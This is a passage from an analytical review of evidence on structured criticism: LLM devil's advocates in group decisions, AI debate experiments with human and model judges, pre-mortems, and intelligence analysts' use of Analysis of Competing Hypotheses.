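In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked 350 people in 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction and then saw one from RiskComp, an AI model the researchers had deliberately trained on skewed data. The group then discussed the case, and the majority's final view became its decision. Participants learned the real outcomes only for practice cases.

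In four of the five conditions, GPT-3.5 joined the discussion as devil's advocate. It opposed either RiskComp's prediction or the group's initial majority view, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or kept replying throughout the discussion. Only the advocate that opposed RiskComp and kept replying made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no advocate. The gain was 0.135 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269).

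That evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.047, and if the advocates had no effect, four independent tests would still produce at least one result below 0.05 nearly a fifth of the time. None of the advocates significantly reduced groups' reliance on RiskComp when it was wrong, which is when an advocate opposing RiskComp should have been most useful. Opposing the majority had no significant effect, but the difference between opposing the majority and opposing RiskComp also fell just short of significance (p = 0.064).

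People in the most accurate condition rated their own performance lower than people in any other condition did, and thought less of the information their teammates gave them. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument made participants uncomfortable. Choosing a method by how successful people felt would have meant rejecting the only advocate that appeared to improve accuracy.

Some later work has measured only these reactions. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports a trial of a language-model devil's advocate in groups whose members had unequal power. The researchers measured whether people felt safe to speak, whether they gave their opinions, and how satisfied they were. One junior member felt less isolated with the model on their side, but the effect on decisions was subtle, and another wondered whether it was worth the mental effort. *Investigating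 LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a follow-up, compared two ways of helping a junior member who disagreed. When the model made its own counterarguments, the discussion broadened and the atmosphere improved. When it instead reworded the junior member's message to keep it anonymous, people often felt less safe and less satisfied. A sincere objection may therefore lose some of its value when a machine passes it on.

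In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, groups chose the right job candidate more often when a language model facilitated their discussion. The model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and played devil's advocate when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon. The researchers didn't test these separately, so it's unclear how much of the gain, if any, came from playing devil's advocate.

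Two details of that experiment affect how far it supports assigned criticism. The information each member received pointed to a different candidate, so the groups had real disagreement from the start. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the model had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from members accepting an answer that someone in the group had already found.

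*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event, again with the relevant facts divided among each group's members. A language-model facilitator got the groups to share more information, but neither the model nor a human facilitator significantly changed their final decisions.

### Assigned advocates before a judge

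The Catholic Church set up the devil's advocate procedure in 1587, as Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health. One advocate could argue for making a candidate a saint while the devil's advocate argued against it, and other people decided. The Church dropped the traditional post in 1983 but later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, a fierce and sincere critic, to argue against Mother Teresa. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

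AI researchers have proposed a similar arrangement, called debate, for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. In the usual form, each debater must defend the answer it is assigned, so one of them always argues for something false.

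Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 factual claims about COVID-19. They chose 68 judges, half of whom accepted the scientific mainstream and half of whom were sceptical of it. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer that was right half the time. The judges completed 448 sessions of each kind.

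Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer abandoned it in 8.6% of their debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of their sessions with the adviser. Debate also left mainstream judges 15.2 percentage points more accurate than the adviser did. It improved sceptical judges' accuracy from 62% to 69%, but its 4.7-point advantage over the adviser in that group was not statistically significant.

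Judges were also better calibrated after debate than after hearing the single adviser. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after the single adviser. The single-adviser score is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by answering 50% every time. A judge who is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence would score 0.21. The debate judges came close to 0.21 but were still overconfident, especially when they felt most certain.

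An adviser who is wrong half the time is a weak rival. From the results that Rahman and colleagues report, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If judges responded in the same way to an adviser who was right with frequency *r*, their accuracy would be roughly

$$A(r)=0.37+0.47r$$

When the adviser is right about 70% of the time, this matches the 70% that judges achieved with debate. A more accurate adviser should be more useful than a debate, and a less accurate one less useful.

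Organisations without outcome feedback have trouble telling whether an adviser is reliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant later persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. An opposing advocate is most valuable in this situation, because listeners can't learn from experience whom to ignore.

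Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, repeated the comparison on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They recruited 507 people across five experiments, choosing them so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the judges' accuracy in both studies, along with that of a weaker AI model that judged the same debates as Carro and colleagues' participants.

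| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, Rahman and colleagues | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| People, Carro and colleagues | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues | 85% → 79% | 84% → 77% |

The judges in Carro and colleagues' debates improved significantly, but unlike the adviser's judges, they had started well below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of their gain may only be a move from a mistaken belief towards uncertainty. When the researchers tested other judges on a question related to the one debated, 58.4% answered correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing.

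Combining the judges' votes produced better results. Groups of judges who read the debate separately were right 62.5% of the time by simple vote, and 65.3% when the researchers gave more weight to confident judges. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. An organisation running a debate could therefore save time by collecting its judges' verdicts before they confer.

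Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. This fits earlier experiments, in which debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. The advantage shrank when the judge had the text too.

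### Why assigned critics help some listeners

The answer may depend on who hears the criticism. A group that has settled on a view may see an appointed critic as playing a role and defend itself, while a separate judge can treat the same arguments as claims to check. If so, the critic's sincerity matters a great deal inside a team but much less in front of a judge.

The experiment by Chiang and colleagues fits the explanation loosely. An advocate who attacked the group's own majority had no measurable effect, while one who attacked a machine's advice, which was in effect somebody else's claim, may have helped. The results for devil's advocacy in human groups don't fit as well. Kasi found that appointed advocates made groups more accurate even though they were challenging fellow members, and so did Waddell and colleagues. Schwenk's pooled results also favoured devil's advocacy. These findings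 show that groups don't simply ignore a critic who is playing a role, but they don't contradict Nemeth, because the researchers compared an advocate with no advocate, not with a sincere dissenter.

The successful judges weren't neutral either. Rahman and colleagues chose people for their beliefs about COVID-19, and debate still moved sceptical judges towards the truth. These judges had not built the case they were judging or defended it to colleagues, and that separation may be what matters. The experiments can't confirm this, because they included no judges who had done those things.

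Whether claims can be checked may matter more than who is listening. No fact could settle the fair award in Nemeth's injury case, but in Waddell and colleagues' task an objection could lead someone to produce a fact that changed the answer. A debate gives the judge at least one way to check claims, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors. Without an opponent, an adviser may gain little advantage from being right. Jones and colleagues found that assistants arguing for a true answer were more persuasive than those arguing for a false one only when participants were already confident of their own answer.

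The most direct evidence about checking comes from Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They had AI models solve programming and logic problems, and weaker models judge whether each solution was correct. In one condition, the judge heard only from the model that wrote the solution. In another, it also heard from a critic, who was free to agree or disagree. No model had to argue for an answer it thought was wrong, so the comparison avoids the problem of the adviser who is wrong half the time, and the critic resembles a sincere dissenter more than a devil's advocate.

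The critic helped in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and became hardly any more likely to reject correct ones. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims, for example by trying an input that was supposed to break the program. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did far less checking of its own once it had the critique, which it just summarised.

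Elasky and colleagues note that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful pairings were also those with the most capable models. Their judges were AI models too, and people may react differently. Still, the result suggests that review can do harm because a judge may rely on the existence of a critic instead of checking, a problem the experiments on human groups would have missed.

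They also found that a single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit, and that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The back-and-forth may therefore be the least useful part of debate, even though it makes debate feel rigorous.

A decisive test would present the same objection to every participant, and the objection would be correct in half the cases and mistaken in the other half. The researchers would tell some participants that the critic was sincere and others that the critic was playing a role. Some participants would have defended the plan beforehand, and others would see it for the first time. The task would need a right answer, because people who give way to every sincere critic would look open-minded on Nemeth's measures and still be wrong half the time.

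Until someone tests this, the release team has reason to look for a colleague who really doubts the system before appointing someone to pretend to doubt it. Doubters are easy to find on a contested question such as the risk from advanced AI. If nobody on the team has doubts, an appointed critic is still worth having, provided the objections go to someone who did not write the case for release and who has the time and access to test them.

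## Does a pre-mortem make judgments more accurate or only less confident?

In a pre-mortem, team members assume that their plan has failed and explain why. Everyone acts as a critic for a few minutes, so the team doesn't need to find or appoint one. In experiments this has repeatedly made people less confident, but researchers have rarely checked whether the lower confidence was more accurate. There is better evidence that pre-mortems help with plans. In one experiment, pre-mortem teams were better at spotting risks that had caused unexpected problems in a real project, and in another they made fewer errors carrying out their plans.

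### What Klein asks teams to do

Klein's 2007 article gives a short version of a procedure from his book *The Power of Intuition* (2003). *The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service handout, describes the longer version. The session takes about an hour. The leader claims to see a complete, embarrassing disaster in a crystal ball, but not its cause, and each person has three minutes to write down possible causes. After everyone has shared their causes, the team addresses the two or three most worrying ones and schedules another meeting for the rest. The team reviews the list every three or four months to check whether any of the problems has begun to appear.

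Klein expects a pre-mortem to work better than asking people for their concerns, partly because people who ask what might go wrong still assume that the plan will succeed, which limits what they look for. Once they take failure as given, they have to explain it, so they think of more causes.

A pre-mortem also lets people voice doubts they would normally keep to themselves. A critic may look disloyal in an ordinary planning meeting, but in a pre-mortem everyone is supposed to find faults. Klein reports that an executive at one very large company suggested a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest waned when the CEO retired. In another organisation, a senior executive blamed a research project's imagined failure on a lack of time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time limits during the 90-minute kickoff meeting, and the project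 manager quickly changed the plan.

These stories show that doubts can surface in a pre-mortem, but a direct request for concerns might have brought out the same ones. People also read their reasons aloud, usually with the project manager in the room, so a nervous junior may still hold back. To test this well, researchers could tell one member of each team about a real fault, as in the hidden-profile experiments, and count how often the others hear about it. Most of the research has instead examined the first mechanism or measured only confidence.

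### How more reasons became more correct reasons

Klein's evidence for the first mechanism was a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, *Back to the Future*. According to Collins's *The premortem*, they found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

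Klein's article describes the same research as showing a 30% gain in people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". The word "correctly" makes a count of reasons sound like a measure of accuracy, but the 1989 result doesn't show whether the extra reasons were good ones. Suppose a team would normally list ten reasons for failure, four of which are real threats. A 30% increase gives it thirteen. If the three new reasons are all fanciful, the team has still found only four real threats, and their share of the list has fallen from 40% to 31%. If the new reasons are as good as the old ones, the team has found about one more real threat.

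The claim has since spread in several forms. The *HBR Guide to Project Management* reprints Klein's sentence unchanged. A management textbook from Saylor Academy drops "correctly", but attributes the 30% gain to "imagining what could go wrong". Mitchell and colleagues' comparison group did something close to that, and Klein wanted to replace that kind of question. *Pre-Mortem*, The Uncertainty Project's online guide to the method, describes the finding as an increased ability to forecast accurately. None of these versions indicates that the researchers only counted the reasons.

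### What happens to confidence

The main experiment on confidence is by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, who presented it at ISCRAM's *7th International Conference on Information Systems for Crisis Response and Management* in 2010. They asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic and to rate their confidence in it several times along the way. Participants did one of five things:

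- critiqued the plan
- listed arguments for and against it
- listed only arguments against it
- did a pre-mortem
- did none of these, as a baseline.

Both kinds of list reduced confidence more than the baseline did. The pre-mortem reduced it the most, by about twice as much as either kind of list, according to Collins. The comparison with the arguments-against list is the most informative because both groups looked only for faults. It suggests that assuming failure has an effect beyond that of thinking about weaknesses.

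After participants suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. Fixing a serious fault justifies more confidence, but these participants had only proposed fixes to a plan that nobody was going to test. Their confidence may have recovered because the plan now looked better or because they felt they had dealt with the problem. A manager who asks how confident a team is straight after it lists possible failures will also see a bigger drop than one who asks after it suggests solutions.

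A smaller experiment tried to separate the effect of assuming an outcome is certain from the effect of focusing on failure. In a 2020 poster, *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott asked 53 students to judge a university's plan for a possible security breach. The plan gave people five days to change their email passwords or lose network access. Some students imagined that the plan had completely failed (a pre-mortem), others imagined that it had completely succeeded (a "promortem"), and a control group did an unrelated task. Only the pre-mortem group's change in confidence differed from the control group's. Imagining that an outcome is certain therefore isn't enough to shift people's confidence, at least when they already expect that outcome.

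In a second experiment, with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between people who did a pre-mortem alone and those who did it in a group. This is some evidence that the fall in confidence doesn't depend on hearing colleagues' hidden doubts. But the students were judging someone else's plan and had little reason to hide doubts.

Listing more reasons why they might fail doesn't always make people less confident. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, studied 227 psychology students facing a real exam. Four weeks beforehand, students who listed three things that might make them do badly rated their chance of success at 6.9 on an 11-point scale, compared with 8.2 for students who listed nothing. Other students, who listed twelve such things a few minutes before the exam, rated their chance at 8.0, compared with 7.0 for those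 who listed nothing at that point. Sanna and Schwarz's explanation is that people who struggle to think of twelve ways to fail conclude that failure is unlikely.

Klein asks participants for every reason they can think of for the failure, so someone who runs out early might become more confident in the plan. The group format may prevent this, because each person needs to supply only a few reasons and hears the rest from colleagues.

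The same experiment also measured accuracy. Four weeks before the exam, students who listed nothing were much too optimistic about how early they would finish studying. Their forecasts averaged 4.4 days on the researchers' measure, while other students, asked just before the exam, reported 0.3. Students who listed three reasons for failure forecast 1.1 days, but those asked for twelve forecast 4.5, no better than students who listed nothing. Listing a few reasons for failure can therefore make overly optimistic forecasts more accurate, though these students did not do a full pre-mortem.

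### When a fall in confidence helps

Suppose someone is 80% confident in each of her judgments but is right only 60% of the time. Her expected Brier score, which measures the squared error of her probabilities, is 0.28. If a pre-mortem lowers her confidence to 65%, her score improves to 0.2425. A colleague who is also 80% confident, but is right 80% of the time, has an expected score of 0.16, which the same drop in confidence worsens to 0.1825. The pre-mortem makes both people less confident without making either of them better at telling good plans from bad ones.

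More generally, lowering a stated probability from *p*₁ to *p*₂ improves the expected score only if the true frequency of success, *q*, is below the midpoint between them:

$$q<\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}$$

The midpoint of a fall from 80% to 65% is 72.5%. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide to better decision making, recommends pre-mortems with a similar example. A team is 90% sure that its project will succeed, but in the pre-mortem the team identifies ten plausible and serious risks, and its confidence might drop to 70%. By the formula, the drop helps only if such projects succeed less than 80% of the time.

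The guide says the team could no longer honestly claim to be 90% confident, but it cites no trial for that example. A team that was 90% confident had already allowed for a 10% chance of failure, and may have had some of those ten risks in mind. How much the list should change its confidence also depends on how many risks a good plan would have produced. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023), ten teams did a pre-mortem early in a year-long project and came up with an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure. If sound plans produce lists as long as those for doomed ones, a team has reason to lower its confidence only if it learns something from the risks on its list, however many there are.

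Overconfidence is common enough that a general push towards caution will often help. The Behavioural Insights Team cites a review of several hundred studies in which people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of 15 percentage points. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. A pre-mortem takes about an hour, so brief training may be a quicker option for an organisation that only wants people to be less sure of themselves.

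The largest test against real outcomes used a simpler exercise than a pre-mortem. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers to state a minimum goal for a case heading to trial and the probability that they would achieve it. Before answering, 212 of them had to give reasons why they might fail. This did not reduce overconfidence. Average confidence was 64.3% with or without this step, but when the cases ended, only about 57% of all the lawyers had met their goals.

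Klein's supporters could fairly object that the lawyers never assumed they had lost. They worked alone, many gave only one reason, and 18 gave none. In Veinott and colleagues' experiment, assuming failure reduced confidence more than listing arguments against the plan, so a full pre-mortem might have had more effect on the lawyers.

Even so, their results show that lowering everyone's confidence can make some forecasts worse. Civil lawyers who put their chances above 75% gave an average forecast of 80.7% but succeeded in only 62.6% of cases, much like the overconfident person in the example. Those who put their chances at 45% or less gave an average of nearly 27% but succeeded about 48% of the time. Taking 15 percentage points off every forecast would improve the first group's average Brier score by about 0.03 and worsen the second group's by about 0.09.

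Among these pessimistic lawyers, those who had listed reasons for failure were better calibrated than those who hadn't. This is weak evidence that listing reasons helped, because the two groups stated almost the same confidence, 27.8% and 26.4%. The difference in calibration must have come mainly from how many of their cases succeeded, and the groups were small, with 27 lawyers in one and 38 in the other.

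In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), Kelly and Mandel saw the same danger in an experiment. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took a three-to-four-hour commercial course that taught a version of Klein's pre-mortem, in which they made an estimate, assumed it was wrong, explained why, and adjusted it. The course also gave them feedback on practice questions and taught them to compare their confidence with a bet at known odds.

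The analysts answered two kinds of question about city populations before and after the course. They were overconfident at first when giving a range they were 90% sure contained the right figure, but were better calibrated after the course. They were already underconfident when saying whether a statement was true and how sure they were, and afterward they were more underconfident still. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident but no better at sensing when they were likely to be right.

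The experiment had no control group, so it can't isolate the effect of the pre-mortem. With only the first kind of question, Kelly and Mandel would have concluded that the course worked very well. They point out that people doing a pre-mortem have to explain why they are wrong even when their confidence is already right or too low. They also cite an analysis of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts that found underconfidence, so an agency that prescribes pre-mortems to reduce overconfidence may be addressing the wrong problem.

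### Finding real problems and fixing them

A pre-mortem can be worth doing even if it leaves people badly calibrated, as long as it exposes faults they can fix. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes in detail. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either pre-mortems or brainstorming. Every team had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same project and recommend changes to the plan. The project was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

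Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes. Those scores have the same weakness as the judges' ratings in the devil's advocacy experiments. But the scenario came from a real project, and the researchers knew which serious risks the people running it had missed. The pre-mortem teams were better at identifying these. This measure is close to a catch rate, and it supports the claim that a pre-mortem helps people find real problems as well as a greater number of problems. However, the study covered only one historical case and about twenty teams, and the teams did not have to estimate probabilities.

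*Premortem light* (2016), an experiment at Michigan Tech, also measured how well teams carried out their plans. Small teams of army cadets attempted six unfamiliar field challenges (the paper gives 48 participants, although a later count puts the number at 52). Each team used a shortened pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams made better plans and significantly fewer errors, and were less likely to get stuck on one approach. The course took no longer overall.

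The errors were mistakes in a physical task, so this result depends less on a judge's taste than a rating of a written plan does. However, the cadets could probably see when something went wrong, which a team planning a distant or one-off event often can't. They had also improved their plans, which is different from judging more accurately how likely a given plan is to work. A pre-mortem can improve a plan while making the team's forecast less accurate. Suppose a well-calibrated team fixes a fault and raises its chance of success from 80% to 90%, but the pre-mortem lowers its confidence to 65%. Its confidence is now 25 percentage points too low, even though the plan is better.

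Other studies suggest that people often do little with what they find in a pre-mortem. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports four studies: 937 people predicted basketball playoff results, 708 made fantasy football predictions, 615 set themselves a health goal, and 85 solved anagrams in a pilot study. Some did a pre-mortem, while others imagined success, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. Participants could then try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing their prediction.

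The pre-mortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but did not change whether people took action. It also led them to blame more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. Gandhi and colleagues call this a self-serving bias. That may well be true for the health goal and the anagrams, where effort matters, but a basketball fan can't affect the score and may be right to blame bad luck.

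The predictions about basketball and football could be checked against real games, so these studies could have tested accuracy directly. Gandhi and colleagues instead compared confidence, reasons and action. Their participants also worked alone, without the manager whom Klein's procedure requires to turn the list into changes.

The game developers did have colleagues and a plan of their own, and they proposed an average of 16.7 ways to prevent the failures they had imagined. One of their main worries was that their games were too complex, but Roose and colleagues report that surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the teams would have changed even less without a pre-mortem.

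Long-term records from real organisations could help answer this question. EFCOG, a group of US energy contractors, reviewed 39 pre-mortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and rated the technique highly for identifying risks. But it chose the site because project teams there already said pre-mortems had greatly improved their work, so a favourable verdict was likely. A more useful review would compare the risks listed in each pre-mortem with the problems that later occurred, including those nobody had listed.

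Government teams may be unable to keep a record of a pre-mortem. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run pre-mortems on national security plans, warn that the results may leak to the press or Congress and that participants may use the exercise to water down a strategy. They have therefore held their sessions quietly, in a trusted group and without written notes or other written records. People probably speak more freely as a result, but nobody can later check which of their fears came true. A team could leave the discussion unrecorded but keep each member's estimates of the plan's chances from before and after the session, then score both once the outcome is known.

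## Does Analysis of Competing Hypotheses reduce errors in intelligence judgments?

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) makes analysts compare several conclusions against the same evidence, whereas a pre-mortem challenges only one. Intelligence agencies teach ACH mainly as a remedy for confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out or overweight evidence that fits what one already believes. In recent experiments, however, people who used ACH were no more accurate than people who worked in their own way. Researchers reduced errors far more by running two simple calculations on the analysts' answers afterwards.

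### Heuer's eight steps

Richards Heuer developed ACH for intelligence analysts working on particularly difficult problems. His book for the CIA grew out of articles he wrote between 1978 and 1986, so the method is older than most of the research on it. He worried that analysts tend to start with the answer that looks likeliest, find plenty of evidence for it and stop, without noticing that most of this evidence fits other answers equally well. His chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, tells them to do the following instead:

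1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword or add hypotheses where necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
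5. Work down each column, trying to disprove the hypothesis, and rank the hypotheses by how little counts against them.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few critical items that could be wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the favourite.
8. Name future events that would suggest the judgment is going wrong.

Heuer explains the matrix with a medical example. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness, because so many illnesses cause one. Likewise, he gives little weight to evidence that is merely consistent with a hypothesis, because an analyst can compile a long list of it for almost any reasonable idea. A single item that clearly conflicts with a hypothesis may be enough to reject it.

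Heuer also warns analysts not to confuse a hypothesis that lacks evidence with one that the evidence contradicts. In 1998 India tested nuclear weapons after US intelligence had reported no sign that it would do so soon. Heuer argues that analysts using ACH would have considered whether India was hiding its preparations, and realised that if it was, they should expect to see no sign of them. This explains the mistake well and shows that analysts could have asked the right question. But Heuer worked it out after the tests, so it doesn't show that training in ACH would have led them to ask it.

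### How counting can favour the wrong hypothesis

Agencies usually teach a numerical version of step 5. The analyst rates each item from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent), then adds up only the negative ratings. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, give an example with five items of evidence. One hypothesis has four ratings of 2 and one of −2, so it scores −2. Another has three zeros, a 1 and a −1, so it scores −1 and ranks higher, although almost none of the evidence supports it.

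Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's point that a scientist can disprove a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. But intelligence hypotheses usually concern a particular case, such as whether a country is building a weapon, and a single item of evidence seldom proves or disproves them.

The rule also leaves out how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence came in. Suppose a release team estimates, from experience with similar systems, that its new system has a 95% chance of being safe and a 5% chance of having a hidden fault. Testers then see two independent warning signs, each found in 40% of safe systems and 80% of faulty ones. An analyst might reasonably mark both signs as inconsistent with safety and consistent with a fault.

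| | Safe | Hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the warnings | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Chance of the first warning | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Chance of the second warning | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Inconsistency score | −2 | 0 |
| Probability after the warnings | 0.83 | 0.17 |

By the inconsistency scores, a hidden fault is the likelier explanation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the opposite answer:

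$$P(\text{safe}\mid\text{two warnings})=\frac{0.95\times0.4^2}{0.95\times0.4^2+0.05\times0.8^2}=\frac{0.152}{0.184}\approx0.83$$

The odds that the system is safe start at 19 to 1, and each warning halves them. The team would need five warnings before a fault became more likely than not. The two it has raise the chance of a fault from 5% to about 17%. The system is still probably safe, but a fault would be costly enough that this chance may justify delaying the release.

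Heuer's own instructions could help analysts avoid this mistake. He tells them to include background assumptions in the list of evidence, so the team could add a row for the good record of similar systems. But that row could contribute at most −2 to the score for a hidden fault, which would only produce a tie, whereas under Bayes' rule the record outweighs four warnings. Heuer also lets analysts fill the cells with the probability of seeing each item if the hypothesis were true, which is one of the inputs to Bayes' rule. And he insists that analysts make the decision themselves rather than leave it to the matrix. An analyst who took all of this advice could reach the right answer, though mostly by using outside knowledge to correct the score.

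Because the scale is coarse, analysts who agree about the evidence can also reach different conclusions just by using the ratings differently. Mandel and colleagues illustrate this with three analysts. Five items count mildly against hypothesis A, and three count more strongly against hypothesis B. All three analysts give A a score of −5. The first uses the −2 rating readily and gives B −6, so A looks more likely. The second uses −2 for only two of the three items and gives B −5, so the hypotheses tie. The third reserves −2 for extreme cases and gives B −3, so B looks more likely.

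### Early tests

According to *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, a technical report by Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), there had been only one earlier experiment on ACH. In that experiment, Folker (1999) found that the method helped intelligence analysts identify the correct answer to one problem but not to another.

Cheikes and colleagues ran an experiment with 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. The same four researchers published it as Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008). Participants had to judge whether the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS *Iowa* happened because a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, because friction caused a spark, or because the gun captain planted a device. They received 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round. Twelve participants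 had read an ACH tutorial and filled in a matrix as they went. The other 12 read the evidence and filled in a matrix only at the end.

The researchers chose evidence that at first favoured the crewman and the gun captain but overall favoured friction. Between the first round and the last, average confidence in friction rose from 23 to 32 points in the ACH group and fell from 30 to 29 in the other group. This difference was not statistically significant, given how few people took part and how much their answers varied.

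To measure bias, the researchers correlated each person's confidence in an explanation with how strongly that person thought the next round of evidence supported it. A high correlation suggests that people were reading new evidence to suit their existing view. Among participants with no experience of intelligence work, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among former analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without it, and the difference was not significant. ACH was meant for analysts, but it appeared to reduce bias only in the participants without intelligence experience.

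Even the result for beginners is uncertain. It comes from seven people who used ACH and five who did not, and the significance test counted each person nine times. Unlike the ACH users, the others rated the evidence after reaching their final view, which could have influenced their ratings. Cheikes and colleagues looked for such an effect only among the former analysts, and found none. The experiment also could not measure accuracy, because nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion.

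### The fifty analysts

Mandel and colleagues ran a more direct test of accuracy in 2018. They recruited 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience, and randomly chose half of them to learn ACH before the task. The other half did the task however they liked and learned ACH afterwards.

The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that Acanda made up 5% of the local population, Bango 20%, Conda 30% and Dengo 45%. They also knew which of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, the man had, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The researchers treated the characteristics as independent and used Bayes' rule to calculate the correct probabilities, which were 8% for Acanda, 15% for Bango, 46% for Conda and 31% for Dengo.

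On average, the ACH analysts' probabilities were off by 26 percentage points, and the other analysts' by 21. This gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that ACH does harm, but fairly good evidence that it brought no large benefit on this task. The ACH analysts were also not significantly better at ranking the tribes from most to least likely.

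The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to 154% among the analysts without ACH and 177% among those with it. The difference between the groups could also be due to chance (p = 0.13). When people judge several specific possibilities one by one, they tend to give them too much probability in total, which psychologists call an unpacking effect. ACH has no step that would catch this error, because an analyst can fill in the whole matrix without writing down a probability.

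The one clear benefit of ACH was that it made analysts much better at judging which characteristics were most useful for telling the tribes apart. Their ratings correlated 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. In that group, analysts who rated usefulness better were also more accurate about the man's tribe, but in the ACH group they were not. Mandel and colleagues did not expect this. They tentatively suggest that analysts learn something from filling in the matrix and then lose it when they add up the scores.

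*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the written work of the same 50 analysts, so it helps to explain the 2018 result but can't confirm it independently. The 25 analysts trained in ACH were more thorough in some ways. Of these, 23 considered all the evidence, compared with 17 in the other group, and 15 checked how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with one in the other group. But just five of the trained analysts followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each tribe. Most weighed evidence on both sides, as the untrained analysts did.

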